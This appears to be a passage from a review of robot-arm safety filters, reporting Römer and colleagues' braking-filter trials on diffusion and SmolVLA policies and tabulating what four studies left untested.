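Römer and colleagues ran 30 trials per row on a real robot arm, with the filter off and on. In three rows, the robot runs a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample. In the other, it runs SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action (VLA) model.

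| Task | Success, filter off / on | Safe success, off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks beside a person | 77% / 80% | 0% / 80% |
| Take a block from a hand | 100% / 97% | 0% / 97% |
| Take a block from a hand (SmolVLA) | 77% / 80% | 0% / 80% |
| Put a fork into a printed face's mouth | 63% / 63% | 0% / 63% |

The robot succeeded in 95 of 120 trials without the braking filter and 96 of 120 with it. This is consistent with Römer and colleagues' prediction that success would stay within 5% of the unfiltered rate, but 120 trials are too few to prove it, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11. The evidence that braking outperforms a barrier-function filter is stronger, with success rates of 80% and 43% on the sorting task (p ≈ 0.007). Plots of the arm's movements show the barrier-function filter pushing it outside the region that the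 demonstrations covered.

In simulations by Römer and colleagues, switching off the safety mechanism's braking did not restore the policy's usual performance. Across three tasks, the policy's average success rate was 70% with braking off and 69% or 72% with it on, depending on whether the rules allowed light contact. With its usual controller, the same policy averaged 91%. The filter works on joint movements, and Römer and colleagues suspect that converting the policy's hand movements into joint movements introduces small errors. Evaluators should therefore also run the robot without any of the mechanism's software. Römer's team did this on the real arm for the sorting task, with nobody nearby. Both set-ups succeeded 93% of the time, and the one with the mechanism was faster, at 21.7 seconds instead of 25.2.

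Braking can't take the arm around a stationary obstacle. In the trials by Huang and colleagues, it would presumably have stopped the arm in front of the obstacle until time ran out, avoiding a collision but failing the task. Römer and colleagues designed the method for moving hazards and leave stationary ones to future work. In the canteen, braking suits cases where a person reaches across the table and then withdraws, but a glass left beside the plate requires a detour and a policy that can continue the task from there.

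Römer and colleagues didn't shift the filter's perception or change the lighting, textures or camera for the policy. The safety proof assumes that the filter knows where people are to within a fixed error, so it would no longer apply if dim light made the tracking error larger than that. The trials show that a filter can avoid causing a shift of its own, which is a different problem from reducing the loss of performance when the room changes.

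### What each study left out

Each study lacks a different part of the full on/off comparison.

| Study | Missing under nominal conditions | Missing under shift | Did the shift reach the mechanism's perception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tayal and Nambi | Task completion regardless of safety | The policy without safety training | Yes |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues | Any test of the detector | What happens after an alarm | Yes |
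| Huang and colleagues | Trials with a clear path | Task success of the retrained policy with the filter off | Partly: new obstacles, same lighting |
| Römer and colleagues | A clear workspace for the other real tasks | Any change of lighting, texture or camera | No |

Some of these gaps would take little work to fill. Tayal and Nambi already have the policy without safety training and the altered scenes, so they only need to run that policy in those scenes. Römer and colleagues could repeat the sorting task with the room lights off, using 60 trials to compare braking with no braking. They would also have to record the tracking error to find out whether the assumption behind their proof still holds in the dark.

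None of the four studies tested graded levels of severity. Tayal and Nambi tested dim light at one setting, and Huang and colleagues tested one greater width and one greater height. A mechanism that helps at one setting may not help at a more severe one, so a company that has measured the light in its canteen can't tell from these results whether the mechanism would help there.
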